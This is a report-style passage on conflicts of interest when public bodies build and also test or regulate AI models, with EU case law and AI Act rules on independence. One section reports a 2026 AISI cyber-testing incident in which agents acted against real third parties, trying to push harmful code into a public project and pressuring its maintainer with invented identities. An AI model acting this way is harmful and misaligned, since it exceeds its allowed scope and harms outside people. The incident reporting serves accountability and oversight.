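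NIST has tested its own fingerprint system alongside companies' systems. In 2003, 18 companies competed in a large fingerprint evaluation that NIST ran for the Department of Justice, according to NIST's *FpVTE 2003 Analysis Report*. The 34 systems tested included NIST's own Verification Test Bed. NIST's *pft 2003* describes a separate series of tests, begun the same year, that compared companies' fingerprint matchers with NIST's internal system. NIST's *Legacy PATRIOT Act Research* lists results for the test bed beside those for companies' matchers, which it identifies only by letters. In face recognition, NIST does not appear to have ranked an algorithm of its own.

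This was literally self-review, but NIST used its system as a benchmark and had no product to sell. A benchmark helps testers notice when a test has changed. Suppose the test bed correctly matches 95% of one set of prints and 90% of the next. If nobody has altered the program, the second set is probably harder, and a company whose score also fell by five points has not necessarily got worse.

NIST also had little to lose if companies did better than its own entry. Route Fifty's *Fingerprint ID systems have the edge, NIST finds* (2004) names NEC, Sagem Morpho and Cogent as the top performers, with accuracy consistently above 98%. Nextgov's *NIST puts fingerprints to the test* (2004) quotes a Sagem Morpho director who called the evaluation the "first independent validation of the science of fingerprints". Praise from a winner is weak evidence of fairness, but it suggests that NIST's own entry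 did not bother the company.

A reference tool is one that everyone may inspect and use, and whose maker loses nothing when somebody produces a better one, whereas a product competes for users, money or prestige. The two overlap somewhat, because free software can take customers from a company that sells something similar. A company with its own fingerprint-quality program could fairly complain if NIST scored it by how closely it agreed with NIST's own program, NFIQ.

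AISI's Inspect is a reference tool by this definition. Rowan would not be one, even if the government published its weights, because ministers would want people to choose it over Larch. However, an institute could publish a small model that never changes and use it as NIST used the test bed. If two laboratories got different results for that model, the difference would come from chance or from the laboratories. The institute should not improve the model, because changing it would make it much less useful as a benchmark.

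### AISI's agents and the real internet

Running other people's models is the lowest level of model work, but in July 2026 it led to an investigation of AISI. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent practises hacking. It ran seven models 122 times in total and gave the agents access to the internet. It had also switched off some of the developers' safeguards, as is common in such tests.

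AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that in 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

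| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left messages and accounts on the internet that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Internet access made the test more realistic but harder to repeat.

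The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI also admitted that it had set up some tasks wrongly, which made them appear impossible to the agents without breaking the rules. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not reconsider this quickly enough.

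Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this incident and the similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The timing was embarrassing because on 23 July, two days before its own agents began to misbehave, AISI had published early lessons from testing how well AI companies monitor their agents.

AISI voluntarily disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. Britain has no mandatory incident reporting, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists among the gaps in the country's arrangements. AISI also told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind.

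AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it had since put in place the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that Narayan had described to Parliament, and had reassessed how it designs its tests. It could resume most of its testing that week. Because of the pause, a company that released a model in August or September may have done so without AISI's most demanding tests.

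The outside review is the least satisfactory part. On 23 October AISI published a second investigation, into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. Anthropic called AISI's report "independent", and AISI (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "independently performed" its analysis. They may well have worked independently of each other, but AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each would look better if most of the blame fell on the other's work.

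In August AISI said it intended to have METR carry out a third-party review and that the two were still discussing its scope. The review had not appeared by early December. METR also runs agents, so it had to check its own tests too, and METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during them. METR's work inside Anthropic, which began in October, also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

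AISI's report is unusually frank, and none of this suggests that AISI hid anything. But Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt by AI developers. A second report from AISI was unlikely to persuade them, and an investigator who had not worked on the test or the model would have had a better chance.

An institute that operates agents should therefore choose its investigator before anything goes wrong. The two should agree which records the institute must preserve, how soon the investigator gets them and who publishes the findings. The choice also matters for the institute's ordinary work. If agents based on Rowan or Larch later misbehaved in the same way, AISI would have to judge whether their developers had taken proper precautions, and the developers would soon bring up AISI's own incident in July 2026.

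## Public bodies that build AI models and also write tests or standards

AISI has no model of its own to defend, but several other public bodies do. Research institutes in China, Japan and South Korea train AI models and also write tests or standards for judging them. Authorities in Singapore and Brussels fund models and also test them or enforce rules on them. Saudi Arabia has moved its national model out of the body that writes its AI guidelines, while NIST has started to help develop AI agents.

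The table shows what each body does, who is in charge of both jobs, and who tests the models it builds or pays for.

| Body | Builds, runs or funds | Tests, standards or rules | In charge of both | Who tests its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM and Intern models | OpenCompass rankings, evaluation standards | The laboratory's director | Its own staff, with tools anyone can use |
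| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Models for language, images and robots | FlagEval, FlagSafe, a national standard | BAAI's management | Its own staff |
| AIST (Japan) | An AI supercomputer, a share in the Swallow models | Reference measurements, quality guidelines | AIST's president | The Swallow team |
| ETRI (South Korea) | Small language and image models | Hosts the AI institute, proposes standards | ETRI's president | Mainly its own researchers |
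| IMDA (Singapore) | Funds the SEA-LION and MERaLiON models | AI Verify and other test tools | IMDA's management | The builders, and IMDA in a joint exercise |
| European Commission | Funds models and computing, runs a staff chatbot | Enforces the AI Act | The commissioners | The builders |
| SDAIA (Saudi Arabia) | ALLaM, until 2025 | AI ethics principles, data protection | The crown prince, who chairs SDAIA and ALLaM's new owner | The new owner, as far as is public |
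| NIST (United States) | AI agents, with MITRE | Reference measurements, standards, CAISSI | NIST's director | Researchers at the same centres |
| Swiss federal universities | Apertus | No official role | Nobody | The builders |

Nobody appears to have documented a case of one of these bodies knowingly favouring its own model. This is not very reassuring, because hardly anyone seems to have looked and because favouritism is hard to tell apart from an honest disagreement about how to test.

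### Shanghai AI Laboratory and its rankings

State-backed laboratories are among China's leaders in building advanced AI and, increasingly, in governing it, according to *Profile*, a short study of the Shanghai AI Laboratory by the German think tank MERICS. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* lists the laboratory among the most promising Chinese partners for the British and American AI institutes.

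In February 2026 the laboratory released a science model with a trillion weights. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), the model has 512 "experts" and uses eight at a time, or about 22 billion weights. The laboratory's technical paper, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), lists more than 100 specialised tasks that the model can do in fields such as chemistry and earth science.

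The laboratory also makes OpenCompass, free software that runs models through more than 100 sets of test questions, and publishes rankings from the results. *OpenCompass* (Cao, Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software marks answers. Simple rules can check questions that have a definite answer, and another language model judges essays and complicated answers. The software can also use both in sequence, so that the judge looks only at answers the rules reject. If the rules accept 70 answers out of 100 and the judge accepts 10 of the other 30, the score is 80.

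Language models tend to prefer text like their own, so a laboratory that used its own model as the judge could unintentionally raise its own scores.

One argument for letting a state-backed laboratory rank AI models is that the alternatives are worse. A company that ranks its own models has a conflict of interest, and university researchers often stop maintaining a test once they have published a paper on it. This is a good argument for letting the laboratory rank models from Google or Alibaba, but not for letting it rank its own.

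The ranking that Cao and colleagues printed avoids the problem because none of its 52 models comes from the laboratory. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first. In January 2024, OpenCompass had put OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo ahead of the leading Chinese models, according to Yicai Global's *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning*. These results are hard to reconcile with a crude bias towards Chinese companies. Cao and colleagues do not explain why the laboratory's models are missing. If the laboratory has a rule against ranking its own models, it's a good rule and worth publishing.

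A subtler bias could hide in choices that look technical. The ranking averages six benchmarks, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, finished just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Benchmark | GLM-5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 93.16 | 94.64 |
| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 28.13 | 28.51 |
| GPQA (science) | 85.35 | 86.36 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 95.83 | 94.06 |
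| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.23 | 86.21 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 86.19 | 83.24 |
| Average | 78.98 | 78.84 |

GPT-5 did better on four of the six benchmarks and would have finished ahead if OpenCompass had counted wins, or had left either AIME or LiveCodeBench out of the average. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so GLM-5's lead there amounts to about half a question. People who rank their own model also have to choose which benchmarks to include and how to combine the scores, and they can easily find out which choices help it, though there is no reason to think anyone picked these benchmarks to help GLM-5.

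The laboratory does test its own models elsewhere. Shanghai AI Lab's *Intern-S1-Pro*, the model's download page, compares it with rivals and says that the laboratory tested all of them with OpenCompass and a similar tool. This is self-review, but the tools are public, which is a real safeguard because sceptics can repeat the tests. Few sceptics have the equipment, though. At one byte each, the model's trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, so just loading it takes 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

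The laboratory also has ties to some of the companies it ranks. It made a newer model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, so it now has some interest in Qwen ranking well. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, helped it build the first InternLM model in 2023, and SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, directed the laboratory until he died that December. SenseTime has since advertised first place in an OpenCompass ranking of models that handle images as well as text, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The laboratory should tell readers of the ranking that it once built a model with SenseTime, even though SenseTime may well have earned first place.

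### How builders wrote China's test standard

In July 2023 China announced a task force to draft national standards for large models. *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) reports that the Shanghai AI Innovation Center headed it, with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and three other companies as joint leaders. The centre is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory under another name, or a close affiliate. MERICS credits the laboratory with leading standards work on language models, and two drafters of the national test standard appear to share their names with people who wrote the OpenCompass paper.

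That standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), sets out how to evaluate large models. More than 70 organisations drafted it, including the Shanghai centre, BAAI and most of China's best-known model companies. It requires at least 200 test questions for each ability and results averaged over three runs. Testers who use a language model as a judge must also have people check its work, and may cross-check the judgments of several models.

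The standard calls for human markers with relevant knowledge and proper training, but it has no rule about who employs them, so a builder can comply fully while using its own staff to mark its model.

A score on 200 questions also depends partly on which questions were chosen. If a model answers 80% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200)). Repeating the test with the same questions does little to reduce this margin. Suppose a builder drew ten equally valid sets of 200 questions and published only the set on which its model did best. The model's score would rise by about four points on average, although rival models would get some of the same gain if that set was easier.

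Such differences matter more when customers use the scores to choose a product. Qiao (2025), in *2025金融大模型评测体系”发布*, reported that in December 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Kupasi, a local technology company, presented an updated system for evaluating financial models, intended to help financial institutions choose one. The laboratory and Kupasi are also among the six drafters of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *国际物流供应链大模型评测指南* (2026), a draft guide to evaluating AI models for international logistics. The draft lists Kupasi as one of the first two organisations that will apply it.

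### The Beijing Academy's leaked test questions

BAAI, a non-profit institute that started in 2018 with government support, also builds AI models and tests them. By 2024 it was presenting models for language, images, robots and biology, according to Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024). Its FlagEval platform has covered more than 800 models from around the world, according to Ecosyste.ms' *FlagEval evaluation platform* (2025). On the project's own page, *FlagEval*, BAAI promises "scientific, impartial, and clear benchmarks".

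In 2023 BAAI published a misleading score for one of its own models, the language model Aquila2. After releasing the model, BAAI found that the training data included all 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The questions were in a collection of more than two million examples that another team had recommended. BAAI withdrew the GSM8K score and explained the mistake.

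This was probably an accident, and BAAI deserves credit for admitting it. But the leak probably raised its own model's score, and outsiders could not have detected it from the score alone, because a model that has memorised the answers looks the same as one that is good at mathematics. They would have had to search the training data, which most developers keep private.

BAAI's newer project, FlagSafe, involves more outsiders. BAAI released this platform for studying attacks on models and defences against them in May 2026 with several universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). These partners make it harder for BAAI to shape the tests in its own favour, provided they can object to a test and publish the objection.

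### How an outsider could look for favouring

One way to check whether a builder's test favours its own model is to compare the results with those of a similar test from an unrelated laboratory. Suppose Rowan scores 82 on its builder's test and 74 on the other, while Larch and a dozen other models score an average of five points higher on the builder's test. The builder's test is then about five points easier, which leaves three of Rowan's eight extra points unexplained.

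The builder may have favoured Rowan, or it may have trained Rowan in the abilities it cares about most and then tested those same abilities. A Japanese laboratory that wants a model with excellent Japanese will naturally write a demanding Japanese test, and its own model will do well on it. With only 200 questions in each test, a gap of three points could also be luck. A sceptic would need to see the same gap for several of the builder's models, or use thousands of questions.

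Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for OpenCompass or FlagEval. A university could do one fairly cheaply because many of the scores are already public.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has many roles in AI. It contains the country's measurement institute. In 2018 it opened ABCI, a supercomputer for AI research that companies and universities can use. In 2020 it published guidelines on managing the quality of machine learning, which it has since revised. It also works with what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo on the Swallow models, which they make mainly by training foreign models, such as Meta's Llama, on more Japanese text.

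However, these jobs are largely unrelated. AIST's guidelines are voluntary and cover how developers should manage quality rather than which model is better. The Swallow team publishes scores for its own models alongside competitors' scores, but it has also released its testing software. Japan put its AI institute in a different public agency, although that agency and AIST both belong to the economy ministry.

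The conflict would become serious if the government bought only AI models that met the guidelines. AIST would then have written the rules for judging Swallow, which it helped to build. Someone outside AIST could decide whether Swallow met the rules, but they might still suit Swallow better than its competitors.

South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is nearer to a real conflict of interest, because its president is in charge of both the people who build AI models and the people who test them. The testers work in the country's AI institute, which ETRI has hosted since November 2024 and which has its own director. ETRI's researchers have built small language models and image generators, and have also proposed international standards for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

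In 2025 ETRI joined a team led by NC AI, which belongs to a games company, in a government competition to build a national foundation model. The science ministry, which oversees ETRI, ran the competition. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated the team in the first round, even though it included ETRI.

The AI institute is a separate part of ETRI and did not decide the competition, so the result is not direct evidence about it. But if the team had won, any safety test by the institute would have covered a national model that ETRI, its host, had helped to build. The institute could have asked another country's institute to test the model, or at least published its findings without the approval of ETRI's president.

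### Singapore pays for models and writes test tools

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops and regulates the telecoms and media industries. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a set of tools companies can use to test their own AI systems, and it later set up a non-profit foundation to look after the tools. In 2024 it added Project Moonshot, which tests language models.

IMDA does not train large language models itself. In December 2023, it and two other public organisations announced a S$70 million programme to build models for Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, builds the SEA-LION models. The public research agency A*STAR builds MERaLiON, which also processes speech. IMDA and the National Research Foundation had already paid for the university centre that became Singapore's AI institute.

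In late 2024 IMDA invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models: SEA-LION, which IMDA supports, and foreign competitors from Anthropic, Cohere and Meta. Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, helped run the exercise. IMDA could not easily have favoured SEA-LION, because the participants thought up the attacks themselves. Participants from the eight countries other than Singapore also had no particular reason to protect a Singaporean model.

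AI Singapore has a clearer double role than IMDA. It publishes SEA-HELM, which ranks models on how well they handle Southeast Asian languages, and the ranking includes its own model, SEA-LION. AI Singapore's expertise is an unusually strong reason for it to write these tests, because few other organisations have the linguists to write good ones in several of these languages. That shortage also makes mistakes hard to catch. If a test treated one dialect as the correct form, and SEA-LION had learned that dialect, people outside the region would be unlikely to notice.

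AI Verify creates less of a conflict because it reports results without setting a pass mark, so a company with a poor result does not lose a licence. IMDA's position would be harder to defend if it began certifying models for sale in Singapore while still funding SEA-LION.

### The European Commission as funder and enforcer

The European Commission enforces the AI Act against developers of large models and also gives developers money and computing time. In February 2025 a group of 20 European universities, companies and computing centres began OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for all the EU's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from an EU programme. The Latvian company Tilde won time on a European supercomputer in a Commission competition and used it to train a model with 30 billion weights. The Commission also runs GPT@EC, a chatbot service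 for its own staff.

The EU has partly dealt with the conflict of interest over its own AI systems. Under the AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, oversees the AI systems that EU institutions use. But the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, including any it has funded.

For now, these models are too small to trigger the Act's strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers estimate this number by multiplying the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, then by six. Tilde's model has 30 billion weights and was trained on about 2 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.6 × 10²³ calculations, roughly one twenty-eighth of the threshold.

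That could change quickly. In 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a model trained on a whole gigafactory would pass the threshold in about three days. The Commission might then have to investigate a model that existed only because of its own fund, and perhaps restrict the model or fine its developer.

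There is no sign that the Commission has been lenient with a model it funded, but it has had little opportunity to be. Its powers to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, and the models it has supported so far are not the ones that cause the most concern. Before a European gigafactory produces a very large model, the Commission could use its power to appoint independent experts and have them evaluate every model that receives EU money, though it would still have to decide how to respond to their findings.

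### Saudi Arabia moves ALLaM to a state company

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government body, publishes AI ethics principles and supervises the law on personal data. It also built ALLaM, an Arabic language model, and offered it to customers through IBM's AI platform in 2024 (IBM, 2024).

In May 2025 the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched HUMAIN, a company that took over the ALLaM brand and the model's development. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* reports that HUMAIN absorbed SDAIA's model-building team and an existing state AI company. By August HUMAIN had released a chatbot and was calling ALLaM its "flagship" Arabic model, according to HUMAIN (2025).

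Rowan's government could copy this arrangement, so Saudi Arabia's reasons for it matter. The published ones are commercial and national. Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model* reports that the fund set up HUMAIN to lead the kingdom's AI strategy, and that HUMAIN's chief executive wants models that reflect Arab culture and values. Wamda's *PIF, Aramco join forces through HUMAIN to accelerate Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions* (2025) reports that a later plan to add AI assets from the oil company Aramco was meant to speed up HUMAIN's growth and extend its reach. Saudi officials do not seem to have said publicly that they also wanted SDAIA to be free to judge ALLaM fairly.

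The move ended the simplest kind of self-review, because the team that trains ALLaM no longer works for SDAIA. But the separation is incomplete. HUMAIN still develops the model with SDAIA, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman also chairs both organisations. Saudi Gazette reports that the HUMAIN board he leads includes senior ministers.

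An SDAIA official who found a dangerous fault in ALLaM would have to criticise HUMAIN, a company whose chairman also chairs SDAIA and is Saudi Arabia's prime minister. That official may be less independent than an American tester reporting on a model from another part of their own department. HUMAIN says it has tested ALLaM for sensitive uses, but Arab News does not name an outside tester.

HUMAIN is also seeking outside investors as the kingdom limits its spending, according to Fortune (2026). Private shareholders could make the problem worse, because they would have their own money at stake in ALLaM's reputation. But foreign investors might help by insisting on a test by somebody who does not answer to the Saudi government.

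### NIST's AI centres and the Genesis Mission

NIST has written many reference tools, but until recently it did little to develop AI for companies to deploy. In December 2025 it announced two AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that runs several government-funded research laboratories. NIST put $20 million into the centres, twice CAISI's annual budget. MITRE quoted its president as saying the partnership would help ensure America's "technological and marketplace dominance".

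In August 2026 NIST made the centres part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The programme involves more than 15 agencies and over $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). NIST gave each centre a two-year task:

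- The manufacturing centre will speed up the development of AI agents and robots for factories. Its first project is to increase drone production tenfold.
- The infrastructure centre will do the same for agents that detect cyber-attacks and repair the damage in places such as power grids and hospitals.

NIST wants companies to be able to adopt the results quickly, so these agents will be much closer to products than the fingerprint software that NIST entered in its own tests.

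NIST has not made clear how much of the agent development it will do itself. In its announcement, it promises to "accelerate development and adoption" of agents, which could mean building them or helping companies build them. GovCIO Media reports that NIST's goal is to develop agents for detecting cyber-attacks and that researchers at the same centres will evaluate agents. If both are right, the centres will probably review some of their own work, though that is normal while a product is still in development.

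A NIST standard for such agents would be a larger problem. CAISSI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. If the infrastructure centre builds a cyber-defence agent with MITRE and CAISSI then helps write the standard for cyber-defence agents, a company with a rival product could reasonably ask whether the standard was written to suit the centre's agent. NIST described the centres as building on CAISSI's partnerships with industry, and NIST's director has also run CAISSI since July. The August announcement does not mention CAISSI, so it leaves open whether CAISSI will test the centres' agents.

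NIST has no plan to train a national foundation model like Rowan. That is the Department of Energy's job within the Genesis Mission. In August it asked companies, universities and others to help it produce open-weight models for science (Department of Energy, 2026). CAISSI would be a fairly good judge of those models, since it belongs to a different department and did not build them. But NIST has agreed to work with the Department of Energy on the Genesis Mission, which the White House leads, so a bad result from CAISSI would reflect badly on a programme that its own parent organisation belongs to.

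The centres are still new, and there is no public evidence that NIST has changed a test or standard to favour them. NIST could prevent much of the suspicion now by publishing a rule barring anyone who works on the centres' agents from drafting standards for agents or deciding how to test them.

### Apertus: a public model without a standards role

Switzerland has kept building AI models separate from officially testing them, though perhaps not by design. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open language model in two sizes. Public money paid for most of it. The national measurement institute and the national standards association are separate organisations, and the universities have no official power to approve or rank models.

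Apertus's developers tested the model themselves, as nearly all developers do, but they also published its weights, its code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Outsiders can therefore search that data for leaked test questions, like those BAAI found in its own training data, without waiting for the developers to disclose them.

The model is also large enough for the separation between its builders and its regulator to be useful. The bigger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion text fragments, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, nearly two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If a successor passes the threshold and its builders offer it in the EU, the European Commission will be able to investigate a model that it neither built nor paid for.

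A drawback of the Swiss arrangement is that people who have trained a model as large as Apertus know things that official testers need, but the country has no AI institute where they could easily use that knowledge. Some of it reaches the public through research instead. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow published COMPL-AI, a set of tests for language models based on the requirements of the AI Act.

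Even the Swiss universities both build models and write tests, but nobody has to use COMPL-AI, and a developer who thinks it unfair can choose another test. If the Commission adopted it as the official way to check general-purpose models, ETH Zurich would be both a model developer and a writer of the official test, without having asked for that double role.

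## Laws and professional rules on judging one's own products

Few laws were written with public AI builders in mind, but European courts have dealt with the conflict of interest between making products and judging them in other trades, and inspectors and engineers have professional rules about it. An invented public institute in an EU country, Tarn, can show how these would apply. Tarn trains an AI model, Rowan, and sells it to hospitals as part of medical software. It also tests competing products, including one that a company, Aldine, built on another model, Larch, and it advises the committee writing a standard for such software.

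### The telephone operator that approved its rivals

In the 1980s the Régie des Télégraphes et des Téléphones (RTT) ran Belgium's telephone network as a state monopoly. It supplied each subscriber's first telephone and competed with shops to sell second ones. Subscribers could connect a telephone from another seller only if the RTT had approved that type, and the RTT also wrote the technical requirements.

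The retailer GB-Inno-BM sold cheap imported telephones without telling customers that the RTT had not approved them. When the RTT sued, the retailer argued that the approval system was unlawful because the RTT competed with the companies whose telephones it approved. A Brussels court referred this question to the European Court of Justice.

Darmon (1989), the advocate general who advised the Court before it ruled, sided with the RTT on the main point in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon*. He noted that the requirements, procedure and fee were the same for Belgian and imported telephones. He accepted that a competitor might be more likely to misuse a power of approval, but thought the law should punish actual misuse, not the possibility of it. His example of actual misuse was the French postal authorities, who had systematically refused to approve British franking machines. He would have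 let the RTT keep its power of approval if companies could challenge a refusal in court, where judges could call on technical experts.

The Court disagreed in December 1991, in *RTT v GB-Inno-BM*. It reasoned that competition is fair only if competitors have equal opportunities, and that a seller that writes the specifications and grants the approvals can decide at will which rival products people may use. EU competition law therefore prevents a government from giving both powers to a network operator that also sells telephones. An independent body must do both jobs. The Court also held that the rules on free trade in goods forbid giving the operator the power to approve rival products if companies cannot challenge its decisions in court.

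GB-Inno-BM did not have to prove that the RTT had ever treated a rival unfairly. This approach suits AI testing well, because favouritism there is hard to prove.

From July 1989, a directive on telecoms equipment barred any undertaking that sold in the sector from approving equipment, even if someone else set the specifications. The directive's preamble, on EUR-Lex, calls for bodies "independent of competitors" both to draw up the rules and to apply them. A case that the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 1993 involved this division of work. A minister had set the requirements for radio equipment, and the Belgian operator only checked equipment against them.

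### Motorcycles and football

The later cases from the Court of Justice of the EU involve sport. *Case C-49/07* (2008), usually called MOTOE, concerned a Greek association of motorcycling clubs that wanted to hold races. Greek law required the consent of ELPA, the national automobile club, which also organised races and signed sponsorship and advertising contracts for them. The association never got its permit and sued the Greek state for damages.

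The Court held that competition law could apply to ELPA, even though it was a non-profit organisation, because it organised and marketed races. A government could not give such a body a power of consent without making that power subject to restrictions, obligations and review.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023) extended this reasoning to FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football. Both run competitions and earn money from them, and their statutes let them refuse permission for competitions run by others. When a company announced a rival "Super League", FIFA and UEFA threatened to exclude clubs and players that joined it. The Court held that such a power is an abuse of a dominant position if it is not subject to transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate rules.

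The criteria for approval must be clear and precise enough to allow review of a decision, and there must be time limits short enough that delay does not keep a competitor out of the market. The Court also held that these conditions apply whether a government granted the power or the organisation acquired it by its own conduct. Tarn could acquire such power without any law if every public hospital refused to buy software that Tarn had not tested, because Aldine would then need Tarn's approval in practice.

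The sports rulings require a milder remedy than the telephone ruling. The Court told the RTT's government to find an independent body, but FIFA and UEFA may keep both organising and approving competitions if they write proper rules. EU Law Analysis' *The treatment of governing bodies in sport as ‘gatekeepers’* (2024) notes that the Court deliberately confined the football judgment mainly to the rules on prior approval. The Court did not rule on the Super League project or on whether FIFA and UEFA should exist in their present form.

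The Court cited the telephone case with approval in 2023, so it has not abandoned the stricter view. A cautious lawyer would tell Tarn that published criteria may be enough if it only approves rival products, but that it should not write the requirements as well.

### When a public institute counts as a business

These rulings apply to "undertakings", EU law's term for any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form or funding. Economic activity means offering goods or services on a market. The rulings would therefore apply to Tarn if it sold Rowan to hospitals, even though Tarn is a public body.

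The Court looks at each activity separately. In 2009 it rejected a complaint by Selex, an Italian maker of air traffic systems, against Eurocontrol, Europe's intergovernmental air traffic organisation. It held that Eurocontrol was not acting as an undertaking when it prepared technical standards, bought prototypes for research or advised national authorities. Tarn's advice on the hospital standard would probably fall outside competition law for the same reason, but the sale of Rowan would not.

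Under the telephone and sports rulings, an undertaking also had to hold a dominant position, which Tarn might not have if hospitals could choose among a dozen good products. However, Darmon thought that an exclusive power of approval could help make a seller dominant, and the same could be true of Tarn.

The rulings would probably not reach a public AI body in several common situations:

- It trains models only for research, or runs one only for its own officials, and offers nothing on a market.
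- It publishes test results that customers can ignore, and nobody needs its consent to sell a model.
- It enforces the law and funds models but does not sell them, as the European Commission does.
- It is outside the EU, like AISI and CAISSI, and its decisions do not control access to the European market.

Giving a model away is harder to classify. Free release by a university looks like research, but a free service that competes with paid ones and earns money in some other way may well be an economic activity. Releasing Apertus, the Swiss public model, would probably count as non-economic.

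### Independence under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act expressly includes public authorities in its definition of a "provider", the organisation responsible for an AI system or model. A public body can be a provider even if it is not a business and charges nothing.

The Act creates several roles that Tarn might want. A notified body is an organisation, often private, that a government has approved to check high-risk systems before they go on sale. A notifying authority approves and supervises those bodies. A market surveillance authority deals with systems already on the market.

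**Notified bodies.** Article 31 is the strictest. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. Neither the body itself, its senior managers nor its assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They may not do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence, either. (There is an exception for systems that the body needs for its own operations.)

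Tarn therefore could not become a notified body for hospital software. It would not be independent of Rowan's provider, and it would also fail the independence requirement for Larch, because Tarn competes with Aldine. A separate testing department would not solve this, since the ban covers the whole body. Tarn could not do the tests as a subcontractor either, because Article 33 requires subcontractors to meet the same conditions.

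**Notifying authorities.** Article 28 requires notifying authorities to avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies they supervise. The people who decide on an application must be different from those who assessed it. The authority may not do the work of a notified body or sell consultancy. Article 28 doesn't mention building AI, but if Tarn were the notifying authority, the organisation that judged Rowan would depend on Tarn for its own approval. A private verifier licensed by a body with its own model would be in the same position.

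**National authorities.** Article 70 requires notifying and market surveillance authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. One authority may do both jobs if it respects these principles. The article is much less specific than Article 31 and does not expressly forbid an authority to sell a model. Still, Tarn would struggle to show that it was unbiased if it had to decide whether to order Rowan off the market.

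EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves Article 31 and the independence rules in Articles 28 and 70 unchanged, but makes it easier to become a notified body. An organisation that wants approval under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can now make a single application where the product law allows it. The authority that handles the product law will normally handle the AI approval too.

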